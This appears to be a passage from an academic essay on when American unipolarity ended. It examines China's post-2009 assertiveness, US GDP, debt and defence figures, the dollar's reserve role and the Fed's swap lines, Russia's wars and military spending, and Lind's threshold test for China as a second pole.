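After the Soviet collapse, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping advised his successors to "hide capabilities and bide time", meaning that China should avoid alarming the United States and its neighbours while it developed. In Brookings' *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness?*, Rush Doshi points out that Deng and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao all tied this advice to the "international balance of power", which he reads as a polite reference to the gap between China and the United States. The policy was therefore meant to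 lapse once the gap had narrowed enough. In 2009 Hu told a conference of China's ambassadors that the country should "actively accomplish something". Party texts treat this phrase as the opposite of "hide capabilities and bide time", so by stressing it Hu was moving away from Deng's advice.

Doshi links Hu's words to China's actions. In 2009 the party's top leadership reportedly approved work to turn an unfinished Soviet ship into China's first aircraft carrier. In the same speech Hu called for a network of roads, railways and energy links with neighbouring countries and took a firmer line on territorial disputes. But by Doshi's account Hu had begun to push for a long-range navy in 2003 and 2004, well before the crisis. The crisis may have made China's leaders more willing to fund and pursue plans they already had.

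Other specialists doubt that there was a sharp turn. *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, a 2009 Jamestown Foundation analysis of the speech, found mostly familiar themes, with three "modest but significant" additions, including a greater emphasis on soft power. Doshi could use a fuller text, which the party published in Hu's selected works in 2016. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard argued that most of the incidents of 2009 and 2010 that had persuaded American commentators of a change, such as China's conduct at the Copenhagen climate conference, resembled earlier Chinese behaviour. Jerdén, in *The Assertive China Narrative*, added evidence against a change in those years and blamed academic experts for spreading the story.

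These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Doshi studies what leaders told their own officials, and a new guideline may take years to show up in conduct. But the critics' evidence counts against dating the end of unipolarity by the start of Chinese competition, since little of that competition was visible in 2009.

According to Doshi, even Chinese commentators still expected the United States to remain the sole superpower after the crisis. In 2009 Yuan Peng, who led American studies at a think tank belonging to China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that the United States faced grave challenges "for the first time in the history of its hegemony". He called the result "great changes unseen in a century", but Doshi says officials hardly used the phrase until 2017.

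In *The Weakening of the Unipolar Configuration*, Yan Xuetong (2012) similarly wrote that the crisis had weakened American domination and that the world would probably become bipolar within ten years, with China as the weaker pole. He expected China and the United States to pull away from everyone else, because no third country would be able to spend $100 billion a year on defence in the next five years. But he still called the United States the only superpower, because it had far more strategic partners. He thought China could not make the world bipolar without a formal alliance with Russia.

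Yan was optimistic about how soon China's GDP would match America's. He put it at around half of America's in 2011 and estimated that the gap would close within a decade if China grew at 8.5 percent a year and the United States at less than 3.8 percent. At exactly those rates, it would take nearly sixteen years. To close the gap in ten, American growth would have to average about 1.2 percent, unless China's currency also rose. His condition that China ally with Russia is also odd, because an alliance would not add to China's own resources. The two countries had still not formed one by 2019, his later date for the start of bipolarity.

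A rival government's beliefs matter because it acts on them. If Chinese leaders concluded in 2009 that the United States was weakening, they had reason to build carriers and press territorial claims sooner, and other Asian governments then had to respond. Such a belief can help cause the competition that, for Monteiro, marks the end of a unipolar system.

Such beliefs are still poor evidence of how much power a state has. Soviet leaders in the 1970s were convinced that the "correlation of forces" had turned in their favour, but the Soviet Union collapsed within two decades. Doshi notes that Chinese writing on Western decline has its own biases, including a Marxist focus on the economic base and a tendency to see ethnic diversity as a weakness. A Marxist reader would see a banking collapse in the leading capitalist country as more final than it turned out to be.

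### The record since 2007

Layne's expectations were specific enough to compare with what happened. In the table below, the figures for world GDP and currency reserves are based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) data, and those for the federal budget on American government data. Budget figures are for fiscal years, which end in September, and debt means debt held by the public.

| Measure | 2007 | 2012 | Latest |
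|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world GDP at market exchange rates | 25% | 22% | 26% (2025) |
| Dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves | 64% | 62% | 57% (mid-2026) |
| US defence spending as a share of GDP | 3.8% | 4.2% | about 3% (2025) |
| Federal debt as a share of GDP | 35% | 70% | about 100% (2025) |
| Net federal interest payments as a share of GDP | 1.7% | 1.4% | 3.2% (2025) |

The American share of world output has recovered since Layne wrote. It had then fallen by more than three percentage points in five years, and it was natural to expect the decline to continue. StatisticsTimes' *GDP of United States* (2026) puts the share at 26.1 percent for 2025, slightly above its level before the crisis. China's share rose much more over the same period, so wealth did move towards China as Layne expected, but the shares that fell were those of Europe and Japan, not the United States.

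Exchange rates account for part of this. The dollar was weak in 2007 and stronger in 2025, which makes the American economy look larger in the later year. Purchasing power parity removes that effect. Measured that way, American GDP divided by the world totals in IMF (2025) averaged about 17 percent from 2007 to 2016 and was under 15 percent in 2025. At market rates, the share rose from an average of about 23 percent to 26 percent. Neither series shows a collapse after 2008. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, and parity rates to what it can buy at home, including soldiers and shipyards.

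Layne was right about the debt, which doubled as a share of GDP in the five years after 2007 and has since reached about the size of the whole economy. But the consequences he expected did not appear for a long time. Between 2007 and 2012 the interest bill fell as a share of GDP, because the average rate the government paid dropped from nearly 5 percent to about 2 percent. The Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero and bought government bonds, and nervous investors wanted those bonds too. Creditors who feared inflation or default would have demanded higher rates.

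The interest bill did rise steeply after 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised rates to bring down post-pandemic inflation. Since 2024 the federal government has spent more on interest than on defence. The squeeze Layne described may therefore be arriving, well over a decade late and on a debt that the pandemic and several tax cuts helped to build. Even so, the average interest rate on the debt in 2025 was only a little over 3 percent, lower than in 2007. If debt eventually forces the United States to give up its military position, unipolarity will have ended then, not in 2008.

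His expectation about defence came closest to being right. In 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which capped spending to reduce the deficit. Defence outlays fell from about $706 billion that year to about $590 billion in 2015. The withdrawal from Iraq and the reduction of forces in Afghanistan would have lowered the total in any case, so the caps explain only part of the fall. Spending later passed its old peak in dollars, but the economy grew faster, and defence is now a smaller share of GDP than before the crisis.

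That share is hard to interpret. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth took a similar share as a sign that primacy was cheap. A reader who accepts Layne's account would see 3 percent as a sign that debt and benefits were crowding out the armed forces. America's share of world military spending is a better measure of its position, and that share has fallen. An estimate in The New York Review of Books put the 2008 defence budget at $711 billion, about 48 percent of the world total. For 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share at 37 percent. The two estimates use different methods, but method alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size, and the United States still accounts for more than a third of the total.

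### The dollar after the crash

The dollar's share of reserves has declined, as Layne and the National Intelligence Council expected. EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) puts it at 56.70 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But the decline started before the crisis and was faster then. ProPakistani's *US Dollar's Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026) puts the share at nearly 71 percent in 2001. The share fell about seven points in the six years before the crisis and about seven more in the nearly nineteen years since.

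The comparison is rough. When the dollar falls, its share of reserves falls automatically, because the euros and yen that central banks already hold become worth more dollars, and the dollar fell a good deal between 2002 and 2007. The IMF also revised the whole series in 2025, so figures published before then don't match later ones exactly. Even so, it is difficult to find a turning point in 2008. The dollar makes up more than half of all reserves, which puts it well ahead of the "first among equals" position that the council forecast for 2025.

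Central bankers do say they want fewer dollars. In a survey covered by La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l'or et l'euro* (2026), 5 percent of reserve managers planned to add dollars, 16 percent euros and 32 percent gold. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that reserves are the wrong place to look for a shift away from the dollar. The stock of dollar reserves has barely changed in ten years, they write, while foreign state banks and pension funds have built up large holdings outside the official reserves. China's state banks own almost as many foreign assets as its central bank.

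The crisis also arguably made the dollar more important. European banks had bought American mortgage securities with short-term dollar loans, and in 2008 lenders stopped renewing those loans. The banks needed dollars at once, and their own central banks could not create them, so the Federal Reserve supplied them through swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate, with interest. The foreign central bank then lent the dollars to its commercial banks and bore the risk that they might not repay.

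The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines in December 2007 and had extended them to fourteen central banks by the end of October 2008. It removed the limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. At the peak in December 2008, foreign central banks had borrowed more than $580 billion. The dollar rose during the panic, although the crisis had started in the United States. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks made their lines permanent. When the pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the Federal Reserve reopened temporary lines with nine more.

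The Federal Reserve's role in the crisis is a serious problem for the claim that the crisis broke the financial basis of American primacy. In the worst weeks, the rest of the rich world's banking system depended on decisions made in Washington, and no other central bank could have taken the Federal Reserve's place. The Federal Reserve also chose whom to help, giving swap lines to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore but not to China, India or Russia.

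China took a different lesson from the episode. It proposed an eventual end to the dollar's role as the main reserve currency and promoted international use of the renminbi, which investors still could not freely convert (Drezner, 2013). The renminbi has not come close to replacing the dollar.

The dollar's survival does not prove that the world is still unipolar. Sterling made up more than half of the world's currency reserves for several years after 1945, when Britain was plainly weaker than both superpowers. Reserve currencies lose their position slowly because everyone prefers to use the money that others already use, so a country can keep the leading currency for some time after losing its lead in other kinds of power. Swap lines work only as long as foreign central banks trust the Federal Reserve to reopen them in the next panic, and that trust depends on American politics as well as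 American wealth.

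## Russia's wars from 2008 to 2022 as the end

Some writers date the end of unipolarity to Russia's invasion of Georgia, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, instead of to the crash. Others choose Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, its intervention in Syria in 2015 or its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their reasoning is much the same. The United States upheld an order in Europe in which states did not take their neighbours' territory by force. A unipole would have stopped Russia from breaking that rule, and the United States did not.

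### From Munich to Kyiv

On 10 February 2007, before he acted against the unipolar order, Vladimir Putin publicly rejected it in a speech at the annual security conference in Munich. RFE/RL's *Putin Says West Forcing Will On World* (2007) reports that the audience of 250 officials included the American defence secretary, Robert Gates. In the extracts printed in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, Putin described a unipolar world as one with "one master, one sovereign" and called the model "not only unacceptable but also impossible in today's world". He complained about American military interventions and the expansion of NATO. Gates replied the next day that one Cold War had been quite enough. The United States did not change course, and in April 2008 NATO's leaders declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members.

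The war in Georgia began that August, when Georgian forces attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia and Russia responded by invading. After five days of fighting, Russia kept troops in South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, and recognised both as independent. Lipman (2008), in *Russia's "Privileged" Sphere of Influence Meets Resistance*, saw the war as Putin carrying out an old threat to keep Georgia and Ukraine out of NATO. Medvedev then set out five foreign policy principles. One was that "a single-pole world is unacceptable", in the Kremlin's translation reproduced by RANE (2008), a risk analysis firm. Another, reported in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Russia Reform Monitor* (2008), was that Russia had regions of "privileged interests".

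When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, the United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and delivered aid by military aircraft and ship, but it did not fight. By the spring of 2009, the Obama administration was trying to "reset" relations with Moscow. The American commentator Robert Kagan saw the invasion as a turning point that might finally end the democracies' "dreamy complacency" about great-power conflict. But Kagan (2008) did not think the United States had to give up its position as a superpower.

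Many more people saw a turning point in 2014. After protests drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president from office in February, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea, where Russia's Black Sea Fleet has its base. Russia annexed the peninsula in March and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine's Donbas region. It wanted to keep the base and keep Ukraine out of Western institutions. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions and expelled Russia from the G8 group of leading economies, but Obama refused to send Ukraine weapons.

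By June 2014, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Resurgent, the Assertive, and the Uncertain* had declared that America's position as the dominant power in Eurasia was "now history". Trenin, a Russian foreign policy analyst, wrote that Russia had broken out of the post-Cold War system and ended a quarter-century of cooperation among the great powers. In *Collapse of the World Order?*, the Russian arms control specialist Alexey Arbatov (2014) agreed that the unipolar world had failed and that several centres of power were replacing it. But he thought Russia was not yet a full centre of power, and could become one only if it built a high-technology economy and made democratic reforms.

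In September 2015 Russia began bombing the opponents of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who was losing a civil war. Russia wanted to save an ally and keep its naval base on the Syrian coast. The United States had called for Assad to go, but it did not oppose the Russian air force and agreed with Russia on rules to prevent collisions between their aircraft. Eureka Street (2015), an Australian magazine, listed the intervention as one possible end of the unipolar period, along with the attacks of 11 September 2001, the withdrawal from Iraq and the war in Georgia. The length of the list suggests that observers had no agreed test for choosing an end date.

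In December 2021 Russia demanded a treaty under which NATO would stop expanding and withdraw its forces from Eastern Europe. It invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and tried to capture Kyiv and replace the government. President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops, but the United States gave Ukraine weapons and intelligence, and with its allies it froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Richard Sakwa, a British specialist on Russia, argues that the war sped up the end of Western dominance. *Power transition, Cold War II and international politics* (Sakwa, 2023) dates the start of the renewed cold war to 2014. Sakwa considers Russia an "incomplete" great power, as the Soviet Union was an incomplete superpower, but still strong enough to make the world multipolar.

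### The unipolar concert

Thomas Wright, an American foreign policy scholar, reads the same events as a change in how states behaved. In Brookings' *The Rise and Fall of the Unipolar Concert*, which summarises an article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Wright (2015) argues that the most remarkable feature of the post-Cold War world was how little the other major powers did about American primacy. They did not balance against the United States or engage in what he calls revisionism, meaning attempts to change the status quo. He compares this with the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers of the nineteenth century managed their disputes together. Britain and Russia were the leading powers in that concert, whereas in the unipolar concert the United States set the agenda and the others followed.

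Wright thinks the concert ended when Russia and China resumed both kinds of behaviour. Russia used force or pressure in Georgia, Ukraine and Armenia to stop the European Union and NATO from expanding, and sent aircraft and ships to test the defences of countries from Estonia to Denmark. China pressed its claims in the South China Sea and built weapons to keep American forces at a distance.

One can accept all of this and still think the world was unipolar in 2015. Wright says the debate about polarity "obscures more than it clarifies", because states can behave in many ways under the same distribution of power. So the concert could end while the United States remained the only pole. Monteiro holds that a system stops being unipolar when competition emerges, so in his view the concert and unipolarity would end at nearly the same time.

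It is also debatable how willingly Russia took part. In 1999 it opposed NATO's war over Kosovo and rushed troops to Pristina airport before NATO's arrived, and in 2003 it opposed the invasion of Iraq. It may have gone along with American leadership in the 1990s mostly because it was short of money. The government depended on foreign lenders and defaulted on its domestic debt in 1998. Lipman attributed Russia's conduct in 2008 partly to its new strength and its declining dependence on Western finance. If that is right, a change in power helped end the concert. But Russia, though it had recovered from extreme weakness, was still far from being a second pole.

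### Defying the leader near home

Military strength usually declines with distance, because troops and supplies are harder to move and protect. A state can therefore be stronger on its own border than the leading power, yet much weaker everywhere else. It also tends to care more about what happens near that border. Obama made this argument about Ukraine in 2016, when he told an interviewer that it would be vulnerable to Russian military domination whatever the United States did.

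Weak states have often defied strong ones without becoming poles. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, Cuba has resisted the United States since 1959, and North Vietnam fought the United States and won. Similarly, the United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but hardly anyone concluded that the United States had stopped being a superpower.

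Russia also chose its targets with some care. Georgia and Ukraine were not members of NATO. Russia did not invade Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which were members, although they are small, border Russia and have Russian-speaking minorities. The events from 2008 to 2022 are good evidence that the United States would not fight for countries it had not promised to defend, but much weaker evidence about whether it would fight for its NATO allies.

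Syria is a better test, because it is outside Russia's immediate neighbourhood and Monteiro's definition of a great power requires sustained operations in another region at a level similar to the strongest state's. Russia kept an air campaign going there for years, but it was a small one, with a few dozen aircraft supporting Assad's own army and militias backed by Iran. An essay from the Hoover Institution concluded that Russia and China could assert their power regionally, "as in Syria", but not globally. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, most of the Russian army was committed in Ukraine, and Russia did not save Assad a second time.

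### How strong Russia was

The table compares Russian and American military spending. The dollar amounts are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For the last column, Russian spending is multiplied by the ratio of Russia's GDP at purchasing power parity to its GDP at market exchange rates. The results are rough, and the ranges reflect later revisions to the parity rates.

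| Year | Russia | United States | Russian share of US level, market rates | Russian share of US level, adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $56 billion | $657 billion | 9% | 15–20% |
| 2014 | $85 billion | $648 billion | 13% | 24–29% |
| 2021 | $66 billion | $806 billion | 8% | 22–25% |
| 2025 | $190 billion | $954 billion | 20% | about 55% |

Past great powers normally spent between 23 and 105 percent as much on their militaries as the leading state, with a median of 48 percent. At market rates, Russia was far below that range when it invaded Georgia, when it annexed Crimea, and on the eve of its full invasion of Ukraine. Lind therefore finds that Russia is far below the military threshold, although it is close to the economic one. *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (Toft 2025), which applies Lind's method, puts Russia's GDP at about a fifth of America's and its composite score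 at 9 percent, just above the minimums of the normal ranges, 17 and 8 percent. Lind places Russia's number of soldiers a little below the normal range, while Toft places it level with that of the United States.

Russia also mounted bolder challenges without a matching rise in military spending. Its spending fell from $88 billion in 2013 to $62 billion in 2018, according to Voronoi, a data site that uses SIPRI's figures. Much of that fall came from the rouble's collapse, but even after adjusting for prices, Russia was no stronger relative to the United States in 2021 than in 2014.

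The adjustment greatly increases Russia's figures because a Russian soldier or shell costs much less than an American one. An article in War on the Rocks put Russia's effective spending at $150 billion to $180 billion a year in the second half of the 2010s, when the market-rate figures were under $70 billion in most years. For 2024, the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated $146 billion at market rates and $462 billion after adjustment (Breaking Defense, 2025). The adjusted figure is about 46 percent of US spending that year, almost exactly the historical median. Someone who trusts the adjusted figures could argue that Russia became a marginal great power around 2014 and a typical one during the war.

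There are several reasons to doubt this. Most of the historical budgets behind the 23 percent threshold were converted at exchange rates, so adjusting only today's Russia makes it look stronger than poor great powers of the past, such as Austria-Hungary. The adjustment is also crude. Robertson (2021), in *Debating defence budgets*, agrees that market rates greatly exaggerate the American lead, and calculates that China, India and Russia together outspent the United States in real terms in 2019. But he warns that ordinary parity rates reflect average prices in an economy rather than military costs, and may overstate what a country gets for its money. Russia has to import many of its electronic components, and sanctions have made them more expensive.

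The 2025 rise in Russia's military spending relative to America's, measured at market rates, also overstates how much Russia's military effort grew. Russian spending rose by 27 percent in dollars, but SIPRI (2026) puts the real increase at 5.9 percent. Inflation and a stronger rouble account for the rest. Russia's relative level also rose because American spending fell by 7.5 percent in real terms. It fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon's budget, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending.

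Russia was also spending this money on a war, using much of its budget to pay soldiers, compensate families and replace destroyed equipment, often with cheaper weapons such as drones. Military spending was 7.5 percent of GDP and 20 percent of the government's budget, the highest budget share SIPRI has recorded for Russia. The government planned to reduce military spending to 6.3 percent of GDP in 2026, but SIPRI (2026), in a separate study of that budget, expected the government to revise the plan upwards after the war with Iran raised oil prices.

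### Three replies

Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, which budget comparisons don't reflect. Biden ruled out fighting in Ukraine largely to avoid a nuclear war. But Russia had inherited this arsenal by 1992 and kept it through all the years that nearly everyone calls unipolar, so the arsenal cannot explain why unipolarity would have ended in 2008, 2014 or 2022. If the arsenal makes Russia a pole, unipolarity never began, which is roughly what Waltz argued in 1993. Lind and Monteiro both hold that nuclear weapons are not enough to make a state a great power.

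Another reply is that Russia ties down resources that the United States needs elsewhere. Between 2022 and 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon $127 billion in extra funds for Ukraine, of which the Pentagon had paid out $65 billion by the end of 2025. The full amount is between 3 and 4 percent of American military spending over those four years. That figure understates the burden, because the United States also gave away air-defence missiles and artillery shells faster than its factories could replace them. Even so, the burden is much smaller than the one imposed by the Soviet Union, which absorbed most of America's military effort for four decades. In 2025, with the largest European war since 1945 in its fourth year, the United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP on defence, less than in 2016.

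This accounting would not persuade Shifrinson, who takes any balancing as a sign that unipolarity is over. But by that low standard there was never a unipolar period, because North Korea has armed itself against the United States since before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Europe's reaction fits Wohlforth's argument about wary neighbours. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Germany raised its military spending by 24 percent in 2025, and NATO's European members together spent $559 billion, almost three times as much as Russia at market exchange rates.

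The third reply, cooperation with China, is stronger. Three weeks before the invasion, Russia and China declared a friendship with "no limits". After the invasion, China, India and most of Africa refused to join the sanctions, and Sakwa counts only thirty-nine states that took part. China's purchases of oil and sales of machinery and electronics helped Russia keep fighting. But Sakwa notes that Chinese companies held back aircraft parts for fear of sanctions, and that the oil company Sinopec suspended major investments in Russian gas.

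Russia and China together spent about 55 percent as much as the United States on their armed forces in 2025. But China accounted for nearly two-thirds of their combined spending, and two partners do not form a pole unless they act as a single state. Russia contributes by dividing American attention between Europe and Asia. This makes China a more dangerous rival, but it does not settle whether China is strong enough to be a pole on its own.

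### The war in late 2026

Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, and the front line has hardly moved for months. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compared maps from May and November and found that Russia had lost more ground than it gained in September and October, including in Donetsk, the region it most wants. An analyst quoted in the article put Russian losses in October at 54,000 troops, the highest monthly total of the war. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, recorded Russia's sixth consecutive weekly net loss of territory at the end of November, but that loss was the smallest of the six, and Ukraine had stopped advancing.

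Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced an agreement to exchange prisoners but no progress on territory. Russia still demands that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of the Donbas that Russian forces have failed to capture. In early December, American, European and Ukrainian officials met to agree on their positions before further talks (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Putin had "essentially promised" that Ukraine would fall this winter. If it does not, Ratcliffe expects Putin to consider diplomatic options he now rejects (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*).

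Lind and Toft both treat Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine as further evidence that Russia is not a great power. But great powers sometimes lose wars against weaker states, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. If a lost war is weak evidence against American unipolarity, it should also be weak evidence against Russian strength. Ukraine has also fought with Western aid, which Toft puts at about €250 billion.

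But the comparison with Vietnam is too generous to Russia. The United States fought across the Pacific with part of its forces. Russia is fighting next door, has made the war its highest priority, and began with about ten times Ukraine's economic output and military spending. Aid and mobilisation have since narrowed the spending gap to a little over two to one. A state that cannot win under those conditions would struggle to meet Monteiro's test.

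The war has also shown the limits of American influence. Sanctions and weapons did not make Russia withdraw, and American envoys have spent much of 2026 carrying proposals between Moscow and Kyiv without reaching a settlement. Yet the United States committed few of its resources, helping to stop the Russian army for a few percent of its military budget and without sending its own troops into battle.

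## China's growth into a second pole

China's claim to be a pole rests on an economy that has grown faster and for longer than any other large one, whereas Russia's depends on its nuclear arsenal and on generous adjustments to its budget figures. China's GDP at market exchange rates rose from 7 percent of America's in 1991 to 64 percent in 2025, when it was a third larger than America's at purchasing power parity (PPP). China also spends more on its armed forces than any country except the United States.

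Dating the end of unipolarity by China's growth requires deciding how much growth was enough to make China a second pole. Lind's threshold test gives a numerical answer, so it can also give a year, although Lind uses it mainly to judge the present balance of power.

### How the test works

Lind starts from a list of the great powers in each period from 1820 to 1990, compiled by historians and political scientists, rather than from a definition of power. Lind also identifies the leading state of each period, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States from 1900. For each decade, Lind divides each great power's GDP, military spending and number of soldiers by the leader's. France compared with Britain in 1870 and in 1880, for example, counts as two observations. This produces 76 economic observations and 92 military ones. Lind treats the middle half of the observations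 on each measure as the normal range and the bottom of that range as the threshold.

In Kot's interview *Jennifer Lind*, Lind explained why the method starts from a list of past great powers. Scholars have argued for decades about what power is and keep adding dimensions, but they largely agree about which states were great powers in the past. Lind takes this agreement as "ground truth" and asks which ordinary statistics reproduce it.

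GDP identifies great powers fairly well, but GDP per person does not, because many small, rich countries score higher than great powers. GDP alone can still exaggerate the strength of a poor country with a huge population, since its people consume most of what they produce and leave little for weapons or research. Lind therefore also uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which the political scientist Michael Beckley had recommended. An older index based on population, industry and armed forces performs worse. It ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s and India as the world's third-strongest country in 2007.

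The table gives each measure as a percentage of the leading state's level. The Soviet and 2023 figures are Lind's, except for China's GDP per person. The 2025 column uses military spending from SIPRI and World Bank estimates of GDP at PPP from DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* ($41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States).

| Measure | Normal range | Median | Soviet Union at its peak | China, 2023 | China, 2025 |
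|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 44 | 130 | 134 |
| GDP per person | 38–70 | 59 | 37 | 31 | 33 |
| Composite | 8–28 | 15 | 16 | 36 | 43 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 100 | 32 | 35 |

Lind gives two figures for Soviet GDP, 44 and 37 percent of America's. The 44 percent figure is the right one, because multiplying it by Soviet GDP per person, 37 percent of America's, gives 16 percent, the composite score Lind reports for 1970.

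China is above the normal range for a great power on both economic measures that Lind accepts, and within it on military spending. In 2023 it had 153 percent as many soldiers as the United States, which is also within the normal range of 88 to 267 percent. Lind concludes that China is a great power, and that in everything except military spending it is stronger than the Soviet Union ever was.

### When China crossed the economic threshold

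The composite measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, equals GDP squared divided by population. If *r* is China's GDP as a share of America's, and *p* is China's population as a multiple of America's, then China's composite score as a share of America's is *r*² / *p*. In 2008, China's GDP at PPP was 0.62 of America's and its population was 4.35 times as large, so its composite score was just under 9 percent of America's (0.62² / 4.35).

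The formula is hard on populous countries. If China's GDP exactly equalled America's, its composite ratio today would be only about 24 percent, and it would need twice America's GDP to draw level. It also magnifies any error or swing in *r*, because *r* is squared. (Applied to Lind's GDP ratio of 130 percent for 2023, it gives a composite of about 40 percent rather than 36, so Lind's two figures probably come from slightly different data.)

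The next table applies the formula to selected years. The PPP figures up to 2019 are IMF estimates from October 2026, and those for 2021 are extrapolated from real growth. The market-rate figures are China's official GDP converted at each year's average exchange rate. All figures are percentages of the American level.

| Year | GDP at PPP | Composite at PPP | GDP at market rates | Composite at market rates |
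|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 18 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 2000 | 33 | 2.4 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 2002 | 38 | 3.2 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 2005 | 46 | 4.8 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | 56 | 7.3 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 2008 | 62 | 8.8 | 32 | 2.3 |
| 2011 | 81 | 15.1 | 49 | 5.6 |
| 2013 | 90 | 18.7 | 58 | 7.8 |
| 2014 | 94 | 20.6 | 61 | 8.6 |
| 2019 | 115 | 31 | 68 | 10.7 |
| 2021 | about 123 | about 36 | 77 | 13.9 |
| 2025 | 134 | 43 | 64 | 9.9 |

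At PPP, China passed the 8 percent threshold in 2008 and 15 percent, the median for past great powers, in 2011. At market exchange rates, it passed 8 percent only in 2014 and has never reached 15 percent. It came closest in 2021 and has since fallen back.

Lind gives an earlier date than any of these. In Lind's figures, China's composite was 2 percent in 1990 and passed 8 percent in 2002. The date differs because Lind uses the economist Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates, which are in 1990 international prices. A composite of 2 percent implies that China's economy in 1990 was about 30 percent the size of America's, whereas the IMF now puts it at 17 percent. Both are PPP estimates, which require comparing the prices of thousands of goods in two very different economies, and a revised price survey can raise or lower a country's estimated GDP for every year. The test therefore gives 2002,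 2008 or 2014, depending on the GDP series used.

China's GDP at PPP, without the adjustment for wealth, passed 17 percent of America's in 1991, reaching the bottom of Lind's normal range. By that measure, China already had a great-power economy in the year the Soviet Union dissolved, even though China's average income was about $1,000 a person at PPP and few of its soldiers had modern equipment. This strange result is a good reason to prefer the composite.

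### Why the two price bases have come apart

Before 2021 both series rose, and the choice between them affected only how early China reached a given threshold. Since then they have moved in opposite directions.

Between 2021 and 2025, China's GDP fell from 77 to 64 percent of America's at market exchange rates, even though its real output grew faster. China's economy grew by about 20 percent in real terms, but its prices barely changed, so its GDP in yuan grew by only 19 percent. American GDP in dollars grew by 30 percent, partly because of high inflation. The yuan also weakened from 6.45 to the dollar to 7.14.

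In *Bipolarity is Back* (2022), Cliff Kupchan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, declared that bipolarity was "here to stay for the foreseeable future". He had first published the argument in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2021. He pointed out that China's GDP at market rates had risen from 67 percent of America's in 2019 to 71 percent in 2020, and that the IMF expected 74 percent in 2021. He called the system fully bipolar because of this "rapidly narrowing economic gap". The ratio is now lower than it was in 2019. If market rates were the right measure, China would have been moving away from pole status for four years.

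That is hard to believe of a country whose output was growing at about 5 percent a year. A stronger yuan could also reverse it quickly. At about 5.8 yuan to the dollar, China's 2025 composite would have been 15 percent with no increase in output. The yuan has already regained some of its value in 2026.

PPP is also the better basis here because Lind's thresholds come from Maddison's PPP figures, and comparing them with a market-rate figure mixes two scales. Poor great powers of the past, such as Russia and Austria-Hungary, probably had low prices as China does now, so they would have scored lower at market rates. The threshold would then be lower too, and China would have crossed it before 2014. China also makes most of its own ships, aircraft and missiles and pays its soldiers in yuan, so what it could buy abroad at market rates matters less.

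The price basis also determines how much the reliability of Chinese statistics matters. Lind concedes in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025) that they are "dodgy" but argues that China is too far above the range for this to change its status. This is right at PPP, where China's true GDP would have to be less than half the reported figure for its composite to fall below 8 percent. At market rates, an overstatement of 10 percent would be enough.

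### When China crossed the military threshold

Japan shows why the economic test cannot settle the date on its own. In 1991 Japan had 43 percent of America's GDP at PPP and about half its population, so its composite ratio was 37 percent, slightly above Lind's figure for China in 2023. Several of the scholars who doubted that unipolarity would last expected Japan to become a great power, but it never built the military forces to become one. Lind calls such countries latent powers. In 1980 Japan's composite was already 32 percent of America's, while its military spending was 6 percent of America's and its armed forces were 12 percent as large.

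Under Lind's test, the world after 1991 was unipolar because the other rich countries did not arm enough to pass the military threshold. China had to pass both that threshold and the economic one, and it did so later.

SIPRI estimates that China spent 1.7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025, the same as its average since 2016. If the share was also 1.7 percent in earlier years, Chinese spending at market exchange rates was about 12 percent of the American level in 2008, 20 percent in 2012 and 24 percent in 2013, so it crossed Lind's threshold of 23 percent in about 2013. The budget caps and the withdrawal from Iraq were reducing American spending at the time, which made the crossing happen sooner.

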